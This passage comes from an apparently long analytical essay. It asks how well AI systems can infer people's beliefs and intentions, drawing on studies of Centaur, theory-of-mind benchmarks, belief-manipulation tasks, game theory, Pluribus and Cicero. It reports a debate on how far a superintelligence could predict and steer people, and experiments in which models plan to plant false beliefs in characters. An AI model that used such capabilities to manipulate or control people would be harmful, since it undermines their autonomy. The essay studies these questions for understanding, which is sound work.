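Another approach is to train a model directly on human choices. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz and colleagues trained Llama, an open language model, on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, reads a description of an experiment and what a participant has done so far, then predicts the participant's next choice.

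Centaur predicted the choices of participants outside its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to people's actual choices, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models. This means that Centaur assigned the actual choice a probability of about 64% on (geometric) average, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur is a much more flexible learner and its predictions are clearly better, but they still leave a lot of uncertainty about each choice. It is hard to tell how much of that uncertainty is noise, since few participants face exactly the same decision twice.

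Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people by representing how they think. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) found that it could recall lists of up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) found that Centaur still beat the specialised models on some tasks when the task description was removed. Centaur may partly be relying on patterns in people's earlier answers, such as a habit of switching after a loss.

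This criticism hardly matters for predicting the next choice in a familiar experiment, but it matters a great deal for inferring intentions, because a model that has learned habits instead of reasons is likely to fail when the situation changes. For example, a neighbour who knows which train a woman catches, but not why she travels, can't predict what she will do if the line closes.

### Six years ahead

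Predicting the course of someone's life is much harder than predicting their next answer. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families. The teams had thousands of facts about each child from birth to age nine, and the outcomes at age 15 for half the families. They had to predict the outcomes for the other half, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

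The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. The teams tended to mispredict the same families, whatever methods they used, which suggests that they were all missing the same information.

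Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*. They argue that some of the error comes from events that nobody had recorded or that had not happened yet, and some from having too few families to learn from. A better learner could reduce only the second kind. These results show that a person's intentions and circumstances today may determine little about her life in six years. They don't test how well intentions can be read, because a mother may fully intend to keep her flat and still lose it when her employer closes.

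### Chaos and headroom

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an investigation for the research group AI Impacts, that chaos limits prediction in a way no amount of intelligence can overcome. In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, just as 1,000 times more computing power allowed for only about ten more hidden variables. Weather simulations become useless after roughly ten days, when the average weather for that time of year is a better forecast.

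Heninger and Johnson show that neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or quite regularly. Whether this chaos affects the brain as a whole is unresolved. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control anyone precisely over the long term. It is often still possible to predict the statistics of a chaotic system, much as it is easier to predict how a town will vote than how one voter will. This can fail if the statistics themselves change chaotically.

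Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes a similar argument about predicting societies. Each step further into the future may take exponentially more measurements and more computation, so past some point extra intelligence would bring little benefit. He accepts that these limits are real but replies that their existence doesn't show that humans are anywhere near them.

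One commenter on the AI Impacts investigation objects that it conflates the claim that a superintelligence would have limits with the claim that it would have little room to outperform people. An AI that imitated ten trillion clever humans working together at 100 times normal speed would not be omniscient, but it would be far more capable than we are. Others say that an intelligent agent doesn't need to predict everything it can influence. A good pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it, and an AI could similarly choose plans that work however people respond. One commenter replies that steering a chaotic system takes continual intervention, so a person might escape an AI's influence by going away for a while.

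The reply about headroom seems right for inferring intentions, because chaos mainly limits detailed predictions far ahead. It may make the walker's next idle thought impossible to predict, but it has little effect on how well an observer can infer what she is trying to do now. People pursuing a goal also correct for small disturbances. If the walker finds the road to the café closed, she takes another, so an observer who knows where she is going can predict that she will get there without predicting any of her steps.

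Still, even if there is room in principle to predict people better, better reasoning may not be enough to do it. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters perform well, even though the weather is chaotic. Parole officers, personnel selectors, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts, who mostly have to judge people, perform badly. Shanteau attributes the difference largely to feedback, since a forecaster learns the next day whether she was right. An AI could learn from millions of cases with known outcomes, so it might overcome this handicap. However, the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had thousands of known outcomes to learn from, and it helped them very little.

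### Better reasoning or better evidence

How much a modestly better reasoner could gain therefore depends on how much of the available evidence people fail to use. When people watch body language and ignore an obvious motive, it could gain 20 percentage points or more in accuracy. When they judge a stranger's honesty from a minute of talk, a gain of about 10 to 15 points seems plausible, mostly from having learned which features of speech matter. When the task is to predict how someone's life will turn out in six years, it would probably gain almost nothing from the same data.

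Good evidence often makes subtle reasoning unnecessary. Suppose half of all speakers have a reason to lie, and that people lie 90% of the time when they have a reason and 10% of the time when they don't. An observer who knows only whether a speaker has a reason to lie can judge whether they are lying with 90% accuracy. Suppose she also has a reading of the speaker's behaviour that is right 68% of the time and independent of the incentive. If the two agree, she can be 95% sure. If they disagree, she should still go with the incentive, but with only 81% confidence. The reading therefore gives her a better idea of how sure to be, but doesn't reduce the number of mistakes she makes.

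Evidence about a person also has diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each two-hour interview, the simulations' accuracy relative to the people's own consistency fell only from 85% to 79%. A much shorter interview therefore provided most of the information that helped predict someone's survey answers. The remaining error presumably comes from noise or from things the interviewer didn't ask about.

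An AI can learn more about people by interviewing them. The interviewer in Park's study was itself an AI, and it could talk to a thousand people for two hours each, which would take a human interviewer about a year of full-time work. A modestly superhuman AI's advantage in understanding people may therefore come more from talking to many of them and choosing good questions than from drawing better conclusions from information everyone already has. That advantage depends on people being willing to answer honestly.

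## How well do current AI systems attribute beliefs and intentions?

A language model can predict many of a person's survey answers without working out what she believes at a particular moment. Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether young children can work out such beliefs. In the best-known version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the ball to a box. Sally comes back for her ball, and the child has to say where she will look.

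Sally will look in the basket, because she didn't see Anne move the ball. A child who says "the box" has given the ball's real location instead of the place where Sally thinks it is. Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If she had watched Anne move the ball, a child could get the answer right without thinking about Sally.

### The early dispute

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave theory-of-mind tasks to language models. According to Wagner and colleagues, he claimed that theory of mind had emerged in the models after GPT-3, much as it does in children. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, replied the same year with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered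 that she thought it was full of chocolate. It seemed to follow the usual course of such stories and ignore what she could see.

*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared several models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that it could reach a conclusion but avoided committing to one.

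*Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the latest GPT models at the time did badly when they had to infer what someone wanted from their movements. It used a harder version of the task in which a student looks for a food truck. An agent walks around a small campus where walls block its view, and the observer has to rank five trucks by how much the agent likes them. Only four trucks come each day, so if the agent looks at all four and then walks back to one it has already passed, its favourite must be the truck that didn't come. People did better than the models at this and at a related task, choosing a route that would quickly show an onlooker where the walker was going, and they learned more from a single example.

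### What longer stories test

Researchers then wrote harder tests, with longer stories, more characters, and conversations in which some people miss part of what the others say. Models still score well below people on several of these tests. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is mostly because the models misread the story or lose track of what has changed, and only partly because they reason badly about beliefs.

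To separate these causes, Yi and colleagues divided the work between a language model and an ordinary computer program:

1. The language model turns the story into a formal description of the people, places and objects, followed by a list of events such as "Mary moves to the kitchen".
2. The program applies the events one at a time, using fixed rules. It skips any event that the rules make impossible. After each event it records where everything is, and who has seen or heard what.
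3. The language model reads this record and answers the question.

GPT-4o scored 61% by itself on questions about a person moving around a house. It scored 77% when it worked from its own formal list of events, and 88% when it also had the program's record. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model from September 2025, improved by a similar amount on this test and by more on two others:

| Test | Claude alone | Claude with the program | People |
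|---|---|---|---|
| One person in a house (MMToM-QA) | 69.4% | 90.9% | 82.5% |
| Several people acting and talking (MuMa-ToM) | 58.6% | 88.6% | 93.5% |
| Conversations that some people partly miss (FanToM) | 40.5% | 79.3% | 87.5% |

The questions about the house ask either what the person believes or what she is trying to do. On its own, Claude answered 93% of the belief questions correctly but only 52% of the goal questions. With the program's record, its score on the goal questions rose to 89%, while its score on the belief questions barely changed. This is probably because the evidence for a goal is spread across everything the person has done, including what she saw and left alone, so a model that loses track of a few steps loses much of the evidence.

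Even a perfect record doesn't prevent every error. Yi and colleagues examined 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong on two of the tests. In 27 of them, the record was correct but the model's reasoning was wrong. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips inside and doesn't take them. The model concluded that she was looking for chips, but someone who wanted chips would presumably have taken them. Inverse planning makes this kind of inference automatically.

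Yi and colleagues conclude that a test which the program can solve may not be measuring theory of mind. This seems a little too strong, because the program records who has seen and heard what, which is a large part of working out what people believe. Their results could equally mean that the models were weak at one part of theory of mind and good at the rest. The program also relies on rules that people wrote for it, and nobody supplies the rules of an office or a marriage in advance. When GPT-4o had to write its own rules for the house, its score fell from 88% to 75%.

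Another objection to the standard tests, from Wagner and colleagues, is that the questions give away how to approach them. When they asked models how many levels of nested belief each question in two well-known tests involved, GPT-4o was almost always right. Anyone who reads "where does Sally think the ball is?" can tell that Sally's beliefs matter and how deeply to think about them, whereas an observer in ordinary life has to work out both. Such tests also assume that there is a single correct answer and that the story contains everything needed to find it.

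At a workshop on theory of mind and AI in January 2026, the psychologist Geoff Bird called for the field to abandon inadequate tests and benchmarks, according to the proceedings (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026, *ToM4AI 2026*). He argued that the core of theory of mind is recognising how an individual's traits carry over from one situation to another. The false-belief task hardly tests this, because the correct answer doesn't depend on Sally's traits.

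### Answering questions and using the answers

A man may know that his boss hasn't read an email, and say so if asked, but still talk in a meeting as if she had. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from earlier work by Riemer and colleagues to separate these abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to track or predict what others think and do, and functional theory of mind is the ability to use that knowledge to make good decisions. An AI that has to bargain or work with people needs functional theory of mind, but most tests of language models measure the literal kind.

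Early evidence for the difference came from cooperative games. In Overcooked, players prepare meals together in a kitchen they can all see. In Hanabi, a card game, they have to work out what a partner believes before every move. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes a study in which language models matched or beat specially trained programs at Overcooked, where they could usually choose a sensible next step by looking at the kitchen. At Hanabi, the trained programs were nearly perfect, while the best language model, GPT-4-turbo, reached only about half the maximum score. To do that, it needed extra software that made it reason about its partner and check its own moves. Without that software, its score almost collapsed. However, the trained programs got much worse when they played with unfamiliar partners, and the language models coped better.

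### Making someone believe something

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reverse the false-belief task by asking a model to create a false belief rather than identify one. For example, the model may have to arrange for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and the laptop to be in the reception, while Olivia believes that the laptop is in the break room. The model can't talk to her, so it has to send Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia on to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to the reception without her seeing.

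They gave 600 tasks like this to six models and to 40 people recruited online. Each person did 15 of the tasks, so there was one human attempt at each. The models also got a version in which they read a story and answered questions about who believed what, and they passed only if they got every question right. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, worked out from the counts that Slater and colleagues report:

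| | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

(The other two models, both small and older versions of Claude, passed one of the acting tasks between them.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions and the worst of these four at acting, so a good score on a conventional test is weak evidence of how well a model can use what it knows. Some of the gap probably comes from difficulty with planning rather than with understanding minds. A model can answer questions one at a time, but its plan has to satisfy every goal at once, and a move that gives Olivia the right belief may give someone else the wrong one.

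GPT-5 is the exception, as it completed 74 tasks whose questions it failed to answer and answered the questions for 62 tasks it failed to complete. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that a model trained to act may do better on problems that call for action. If so, conventional tests could underestimate recent models.

The human participants may have been at a disadvantage. People in a pilot study did surprisingly badly with a text version like the one the models used, so Slater and colleagues gave participants a picture of the rooms in which they could drag characters around. Participants also had to pass two practice tasks before starting. But the task was still new to them, and they were earning about £9 an hour. People whose jobs depend on managing what others know would probably have done better than 55%.

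People and models all did worse when a task combined more beliefs. GPT-5 passed between 60% and 70% of the tasks that combined three, four or five beliefs. But people and the newer models did about as well at making Olivia believe something about Liam's beliefs as at making her believe something about a laptop. This agrees with the complexity results, in which the number of things to track matters more than how deeply the beliefs are nested.

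The characters in these tasks have no aims of their own and always go where the model sends them. Slater and colleagues point out that their results therefore don't show how well models would handle desires or intentions.

### Agreeing without talking

If two friends lose each other in a city and can't phone, each will probably go to an obvious landmark, because each expects the other to think of it too. Economists call such a choice a Schelling point. Rocca and colleagues use the idea to test whether a model can take account of what another player knows.

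Two copies of the same model play together. One has to act as a tailor, say, and the other as a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. The best choice depends on what they know about each other:

| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | stitches | It fits both jobs |
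| Only the tailor knows the other's job | scalpel | The surgeon has only her own job to go by, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither knows the other's job | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either job |

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten sets of words, with three different prompts. If both players chose at random, they would agree on the expected word about 6% of the time. When only one player knew the other's job, most models succeeded 20% to 30% of the time, and failures usually occurred because the tailor didn't allow for what the surgeon didn't know. When neither knew, most models succeeded 10% to 30% of the time if the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew, and almost none succeeded without this advice.

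Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect in the first two situations in the table, but it struggled when neither player knew the other's job, unless it was prompted to consider the other player's knowledge. It was the only large state-of-the-art model tested. The others were a lighter version of Gemini and open models with at most 31 billion parameters, so their low scores don't show what the best systems of 2026 can do.

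Many of the failures came from a model treating its private information as shared. In other cases, a model correctly described what each player knew but still chose the wrong word.

The test has some weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the sets of words, which may have made the expected choices more natural to it than to other models. Playing with a copy is also easier than playing with a stranger, since copies share the same habits. And "bicycle" isn't obviously the only sensible choice when neither player knows the other's job. A tailor who sees "scalpel" in the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon. If both copies reasoned this way and agreed on "stitches", they would win, but Rocca and colleagues would count the win as an accident. They haven't yet given the game to people, so nobody knows how often two humans would choose "bicycle".

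### Playing against an opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people in two games where anticipating an opponent helps. In the inspection game, an employee chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee scores by predicting the employer. People and models always played the employee, for 150 rounds, against a program that learned from their choices and accounted for how they would react to its choices.

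Without special instructions, several models played very badly. DeepSeek's model shirked in about 99% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in about 95%, which made them easy to catch. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.37 points a round, compared with 0.55 for the 67 people. When Sohail and colleagues told the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average rose to 0.56. GPT-5 averaged 0.53 without this instruction. The differences between people, GPT-5 and the instructed GPT-4.1 were small enough to be due to chance.

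The instruction helped every model that received it, and Sohail and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning about the opponent. This is plausible for GPT-4.1, which predicted the employer better than chance. However, DeepSeek predicted no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than chance, yet both scored much higher than before. They had been shirking in nearly every round, so perhaps they scored higher simply because they became less predictable. A higher score in a game like this is therefore not enough to show that a model understands its opponent.

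The results from rock-paper-scissors are clearer. DeepSeek, GPT-5 and 172 people played 40-round games against three kinds of program. The simplest didn't anticipate the player's move, the second predicted and countered it, and the most sophisticated also allowed for the player predicting and countering the program's move. To beat each program, a player had to think exactly one step further than the program. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and its scores rose as the programs became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly. DeepSeek scored below people overall.

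GPT-5 had advantages unrelated to understanding minds. It could read a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit on its moves, while people had to rely on memory and move within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same list would have made the comparison fairer. The opponents were also programs that kept to one level of reasoning, whereas a person who realises that someone is predicting her can change how she plays.

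### Scale or patterns in text?

One view is that these failures are shallow and disappear as models improve. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, succeeded on one of the 440 false-belief tasks, while GPT-5, a much larger model from August 2025, succeeded on 350. In the word game, the one large recent model did far better than the small ones. But GPT-5 also reasons at length before it answers, which helps with any task that involves keeping track of many details.

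Another view is that models succeed by recognising patterns in text, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done with the transparent bag. Rocca and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes agreed on a word by simple association, without considering the other player. Slater and colleagues see a similar sign in models being affected more than people by a task's setting, such as a hotel or a wedding. But on the false-belief tasks, the standard deviation of GPT-5's success rate across settings was only about four percentage points, compared with about two for people. Each setting had only 88 such tasks, so chance alone could produce differences of about this size.

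GPT-5 moved people between rooms to give them several beliefs at once. It also succeeded at rock-paper-scissors when Sohail and colleagues replaced the three moves with the letters J, Q and Z to avoid the usual words' associations. Familiarity with the Sally-Anne test can't explain either result. Slater and colleagues accept that GPT-5 may still be using shortcuts, which could fail in unfamiliar situations, as could the habits that Centaur may have learned.

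For tasks with clear rules, the evidence favours the view that failures disappear as models improve. Models seem to lag in deciding to think about another mind in the first place, a step that Wagner and colleagues say the benchmarks leave out. GPT-4.1 could predict the employer but didn't use its predictions until told to. Gemini 3.1 Pro could allow for two players' ignorance of each other, but often didn't unless the prompt suggested it. GPT-5 needed no such hint in either of its games, so this weakness may be shrinking too.

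### Compared with people and with mathematics

GPT-5 was better than ordinary people at rock-paper-scissors and at creating beliefs by moving people and objects, and about level with them in the inspection game. Models score below people on long stories and conversations, but the strongest model that Yi and colleagues tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also no better than people at creating false beliefs. The low scores may therefore reflect the choice of model more than the kind of task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released more capable models than the ones in these studies, and those might well score higher.

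These comparisons don't yet show a modestly superhuman ability, because the people were ordinary volunteers and a modestly superhuman AI has to beat the best people. They also provide more evidence about beliefs than about intentions. The clearest evidence on intentions comes from the questions about what someone in a house is trying to do, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly only about half the time without help.

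The tests also leave out much of what makes people hard to understand. Except for some of the food-truck puzzles, they give what their designers consider enough evidence to settle the answer, so a model fails only by misreading the evidence or reasoning badly. Better models should do well on such tests. That wouldn't show that they can tell whether a stranger is lying, because the evidence they need may not be available.

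Slater and colleagues conclude that the ability to plan for other people's beliefs is improving in line with AI in general. Their results fit this conclusion. Among the models they tested, success with false beliefs rose from almost nothing to well above the average person's in about a year and a half, although the oldest models were also small. Over the same period, models improved very quickly at mathematics and programming. Scores in those subjects have kept rising since GPT-5, but the comparison with people stops at that model, so these studies can't show whether theory of mind has improved as quickly over the past year.

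In practice, theory of mind may lag behind mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program and so give a model endless practice with reliable feedback. A computer can also check a model's answer about what Olivia believes about the laptop, because the designers of her world decided how she forms beliefs, and developers could train models in such worlds as easily as test them. It is much harder to find out what a real customer believed when she hung up the phone. Models may therefore improve faster on tests of theory of mind than at understanding real people.

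## What if the other agent hides its intentions or adapts to being predicted?

In matching pennies, two players each put down a penny at the same moment, with heads or tails facing up. One wins if the pennies match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose an AI is trying to match a woman who plays heads 60% of the time. Once it notices this, it can play heads every round and win 60% of them. But if she tosses her penny instead of choosing a side, the AI will win half the rounds whatever it does. Greater intelligence can't improve on this unless the AI can see how the penny lands.

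Tossing the penny creates a noise ceiling of 50%, so the AI can't predict the woman's next move better than chance, even though it knows she intends to avoid a match. People who answer a survey inconsistently also limit how well anyone can predict them, but they don't do it on purpose.

Most of the people in the earlier examples would have behaved the same way if nobody had been watching, but a strategic target's behaviour depends on what she expects the observer to infer. If the woman notices that the AI is playing heads every round, she can switch to tails, and the AI's prediction fails because the AI acted on it.

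She may well change her habit before the AI notices it. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically strays about 5 percentage points from half, so the AI needs roughly 100 rounds to tell a habit of picking one side 60% of the time from chance. If she picks it 51% of the time, the AI needs about 10,000. A better reasoner would need nearly as many rounds, although it might find other patterns sooner, such as a tendency to switch sides too often.

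### The cost of hiding

The woman gives up nothing by tossing a coin, because she has no other reason to prefer heads or tails. With most actions, hiding an intention means giving something up. If the walker at the junction turns right to hide that she is going to the café, her walk takes 2 minutes longer.

An observer who expects her to take the shorter route will then be fairly sure she wants the library. The possibility of deception weakens this evidence even if she is being straightforward, just as the possibility of a wrong map did.

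Someone who hides that she is going to a café still has to get there, and a company that secretly plans to build a factory still has to buy land and hire engineers. The more steps an aim requires, the more there is to conceal. Slater and colleagues had language models and people move characters between rooms to give them particular beliefs. Both the models and the people did worse when the beliefs had to be false. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with false beliefs were about a sixth of the odds with true ones. False beliefs are harder to create because, besides letting a character see some of what happens, the player has to keep something out of the character's sight. A modestly superhuman AI could often infer a hidden aim from unavoidable preparations, if it could observe them.

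### When players learn to predict each other

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) prove in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that, under certain conditions, rational players can learn to predict each other by playing the same game repeatedly. In their model, each player knows her own payoffs, sees every move and starts with a probability for each strategy her opponent might be using. She updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and always plays whatever does best given her current beliefs.

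If a player gives her opponent's actual strategy any probability above zero, her predictions become accurate in the long run. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. If the condition holds for every player, play also comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

The AI can learn the woman's strategy even if it starts out thinking that strategy very unlikely. Suppose she alternates heads and tails, and the AI starts by giving this a one-in-a-million chance and nearly all the remaining probability to her tossing a penny. Each round that fits the pattern doubles the odds in favour of alternation, because a tossed penny would fit only half the time. After 20 rounds the two explanations are about equally likely, and after 30 alternation is about 1,000 times likelier. If the AI had given alternation zero probability at the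 start, no number of rounds would have raised it.

Accurate prediction here means getting the probabilities right. If the woman tosses her penny, a perfect prediction is 50% heads, so the theorem doesn't help anyone guess the toss correctly more than half the time. Reaching accurate predictions may also take a very long time. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that the condition on beliefs is mild when the game has a fixed number of rounds but much stronger when it goes on forever. It then also covers events that nobody could observe in a finite time, such as whether the share of heads eventually settles at exactly half.

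This seems encouraging for an AI only slightly stronger than its target, because the AI only needs to have considered the strategy the target is using, and doesn't have to be cleverer than her. But if the target is also learning, that strategy includes how she responds to everything the AI does.

### Two good predictors can defeat each other

In 1997 the economist John Nachbar argued that when both players are learning, their beliefs are unlikely to contain a grain of truth, meaning some probability on the strategy the other player is actually using. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, illustrate his point with matching pennies. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to estimate the bias. If one player estimates that the other's coin lands heads 48% of the time, her best reply is to play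 one particular side for certain. The same is true of any estimate other than exactly 50%. Each player therefore expects a coin toss from an opponent whose next move is already certain.

The players could widen their beliefs to include opponents who estimate a bias and exploit it. But the best reply to such an opponent is a different strategy, which those wider beliefs may still leave out.

Nachbar's theorem makes this general. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise it as four reasonable conditions that no set of strategies can meet together in games like matching pennies:

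- Players can learn to predict one another.
- The set includes simple variations on its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set has one that doesn't randomise and only makes moves that the first plays with at least some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the set.

Foster and Young's own result doesn't depend on what the players believe at the start, how they learn or how far ahead they look. It does require that they are unsure of each other's payoffs. In their example, the players win and lose treats such as ice cream, milk shakes and crisps instead of pennies, and neither knows how much the other likes them. The argument is easiest to follow for players who care only about the next round:

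1. A perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails are exactly equally good for her. Suppose she is trying to avoid a match, and that winning with tails is worth 1.1 to her and winning with heads is worth 1. She is indifferent only if she thinks her opponent will play heads with a probability of exactly 1/2.1, or about 47.6%.
2. After ten rounds, only a limited number of histories are possible, and each gives her one prediction. Her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that a prediction matches them exactly is zero.
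3. Both players therefore choose a definite side.
4. If both predicted correctly, the player who was about to lose would have chosen the other side. So at least one of them must be wrong.

Foster and Young extend this to players who plan ahead, and conclude that in some games the players' predictions will be substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, however long they play.

This problem remains if both players become more intelligent. But the result only requires that one of them fail to predict the other, so a stronger AI could still predict a weaker player who never learns to predict it. Foster and Young also note that an outsider may still find regularities in the players' average behaviour. Their argument applies only to players who respond to the slightest difference in value. Players who choose at random between nearly equal options might avoid the problem, though they would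 mainly learn that the other player chooses at random.

### Simulating someone who is simulating you

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who are learning about that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) begins with a small set that meets this condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, or betraying the other, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Suppose both players consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply then has the same form, so it is also in the set.

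If they also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply is outside the set. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment.

An AI and another learning agent in its environment can't each be more powerful than the other. If the AI simulates a person who is thinking about it, the simulation has to include her model of the AI. Her model is probably shallow, because people soon lose track of nested beliefs, so a stronger AI can simulate all of it. If two equal AIs try to simulate each other completely, each simulation has to contain another one, and the process never finishes.

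Leike and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that any program can use to check whether some program, perhaps itself, has more than, say, a 50% chance of producing a certain output. The device's answer is correct unless the chance is exactly 50%, in which case the answer may be random.

A program could be built to defeat predictors by asking the device whether the program is more likely to output heads or tails, then outputting the other one. Any definite answer would be wrong. The only consistent answer is a random one, which makes heads and tails equally likely, as when the woman tosses her penny.

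Leike and colleagues use this device to construct a set that contains every strategy a computer could carry out, along with the best replies of agents who are learning about the set. Agents of equal power can therefore have accurate beliefs about each other without contradiction. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three original researchers, say the 2016 paper did not fully prove this for Kalai and Lehrer's case, and they supply a proof. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the set because the set doesn't meet the third condition on the list. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply because payoffs can't vary in arbitrary ways and the device can make two options exactly equal in value.

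When the players don't know what game they are in, learning can still fail. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The second player could win every round by playing the opposite of this pattern, but wins only a third of them. It never tries anything else because it started out nearly certain that any change would bring permanent disaster. Agents can avoid this failure by using Thompson sampling, in which they regularly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely they think it is, and act on it for a while. This makes them explore enough to approach an equilibrium.

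The solution is theoretical, because a computer can approximate the device more and more closely but cannot calculate how close it has come. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that all players consult the same device, though they suggest the assumption may be reasonable for cooperating agents, such as members of a common culture. The theory shows that rivals of similar ability can understand each other in principle, but it gives little reason to expect that they will in practice. Even if they did understand each other perfectly, each would still win only half the time in matching pennies.

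### Poker without reading the players

Good play in some games doesn't require much understanding of the opponent. Suppose there is £100 in a poker pot, and a player bets another £100. Her opponent has to pay £100 to see her cards. If she is bluffing, he wins £200, and otherwise he loses £100. If a third of her bets are bluffs, paying to see her cards neither gains nor loses money on average, so even knowing her strategy perfectly wouldn't help him.

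Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described in *Science* in 2019, took a similar approach to six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It developed its basic strategy over eight days by playing against copies of itself, gradually favoring choices that would have done better in earlier hands. During a match, it improved this strategy by searching a few moves ahead. Before betting, it calculated what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets wouldn't give away the one it had.

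Pluribus didn't adapt to the habits of individual opponents. Its search allowed only for changes in their general style, such as folding or raising more often. In 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). The standard error was about half of that, so luck is an unlikely explanation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy breaks even or better on average against anyone. That guarantee doesn't hold with six players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well is its results.

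Playing a strategy that can't be exploited gives up some profit. In matching pennies, an AI that tosses its own penny wins only half the rounds, even against someone who plays heads 60% of the time. To win more, it has to act on a model of its opponent, who can then exploit it. Pluribus beat poker professionals without taking this risk because they made enough mistakes for a sound general strategy to profit from.

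### Diplomacy and stated intentions

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn and then move at the same time. Hardly anyone can win without allies, but nothing forces players to keep their promises. A program that learns only by playing against itself may develop conventions that people don't share, and earlier programs of this kind did badly in games with several human players.

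Cicero, which researchers at Meta described in *Science* in 2022, therefore used a model of how people play. It learned this model, and how to write messages, from records of online games, and then chose its moves and messages in several steps:

1. It predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. It adjusted these predictions by assuming that players depart from ordinary human habits when they have enough to gain.
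3. It chose a move for itself, along with a move that it would like the person it was talking to to make.
4. It wrote a message consistent with both moves, and discarded drafts that were nonsensical or would harm its position.

The adjustment extends the Boltzmann-rational model:

P(move) ∝ how often people make the move × exp(value of the move ÷ λ)

The parameter λ (lambda) measures how closely players stick to human habits. Suppose people make a certain attack 20% of the time, and it is worth 1 point more than the only alternative. If λ is 1, the formula raises the attack's probability to 40%. If λ is 0.5, the probability rises to 65%, because players give more weight to their own advantage.

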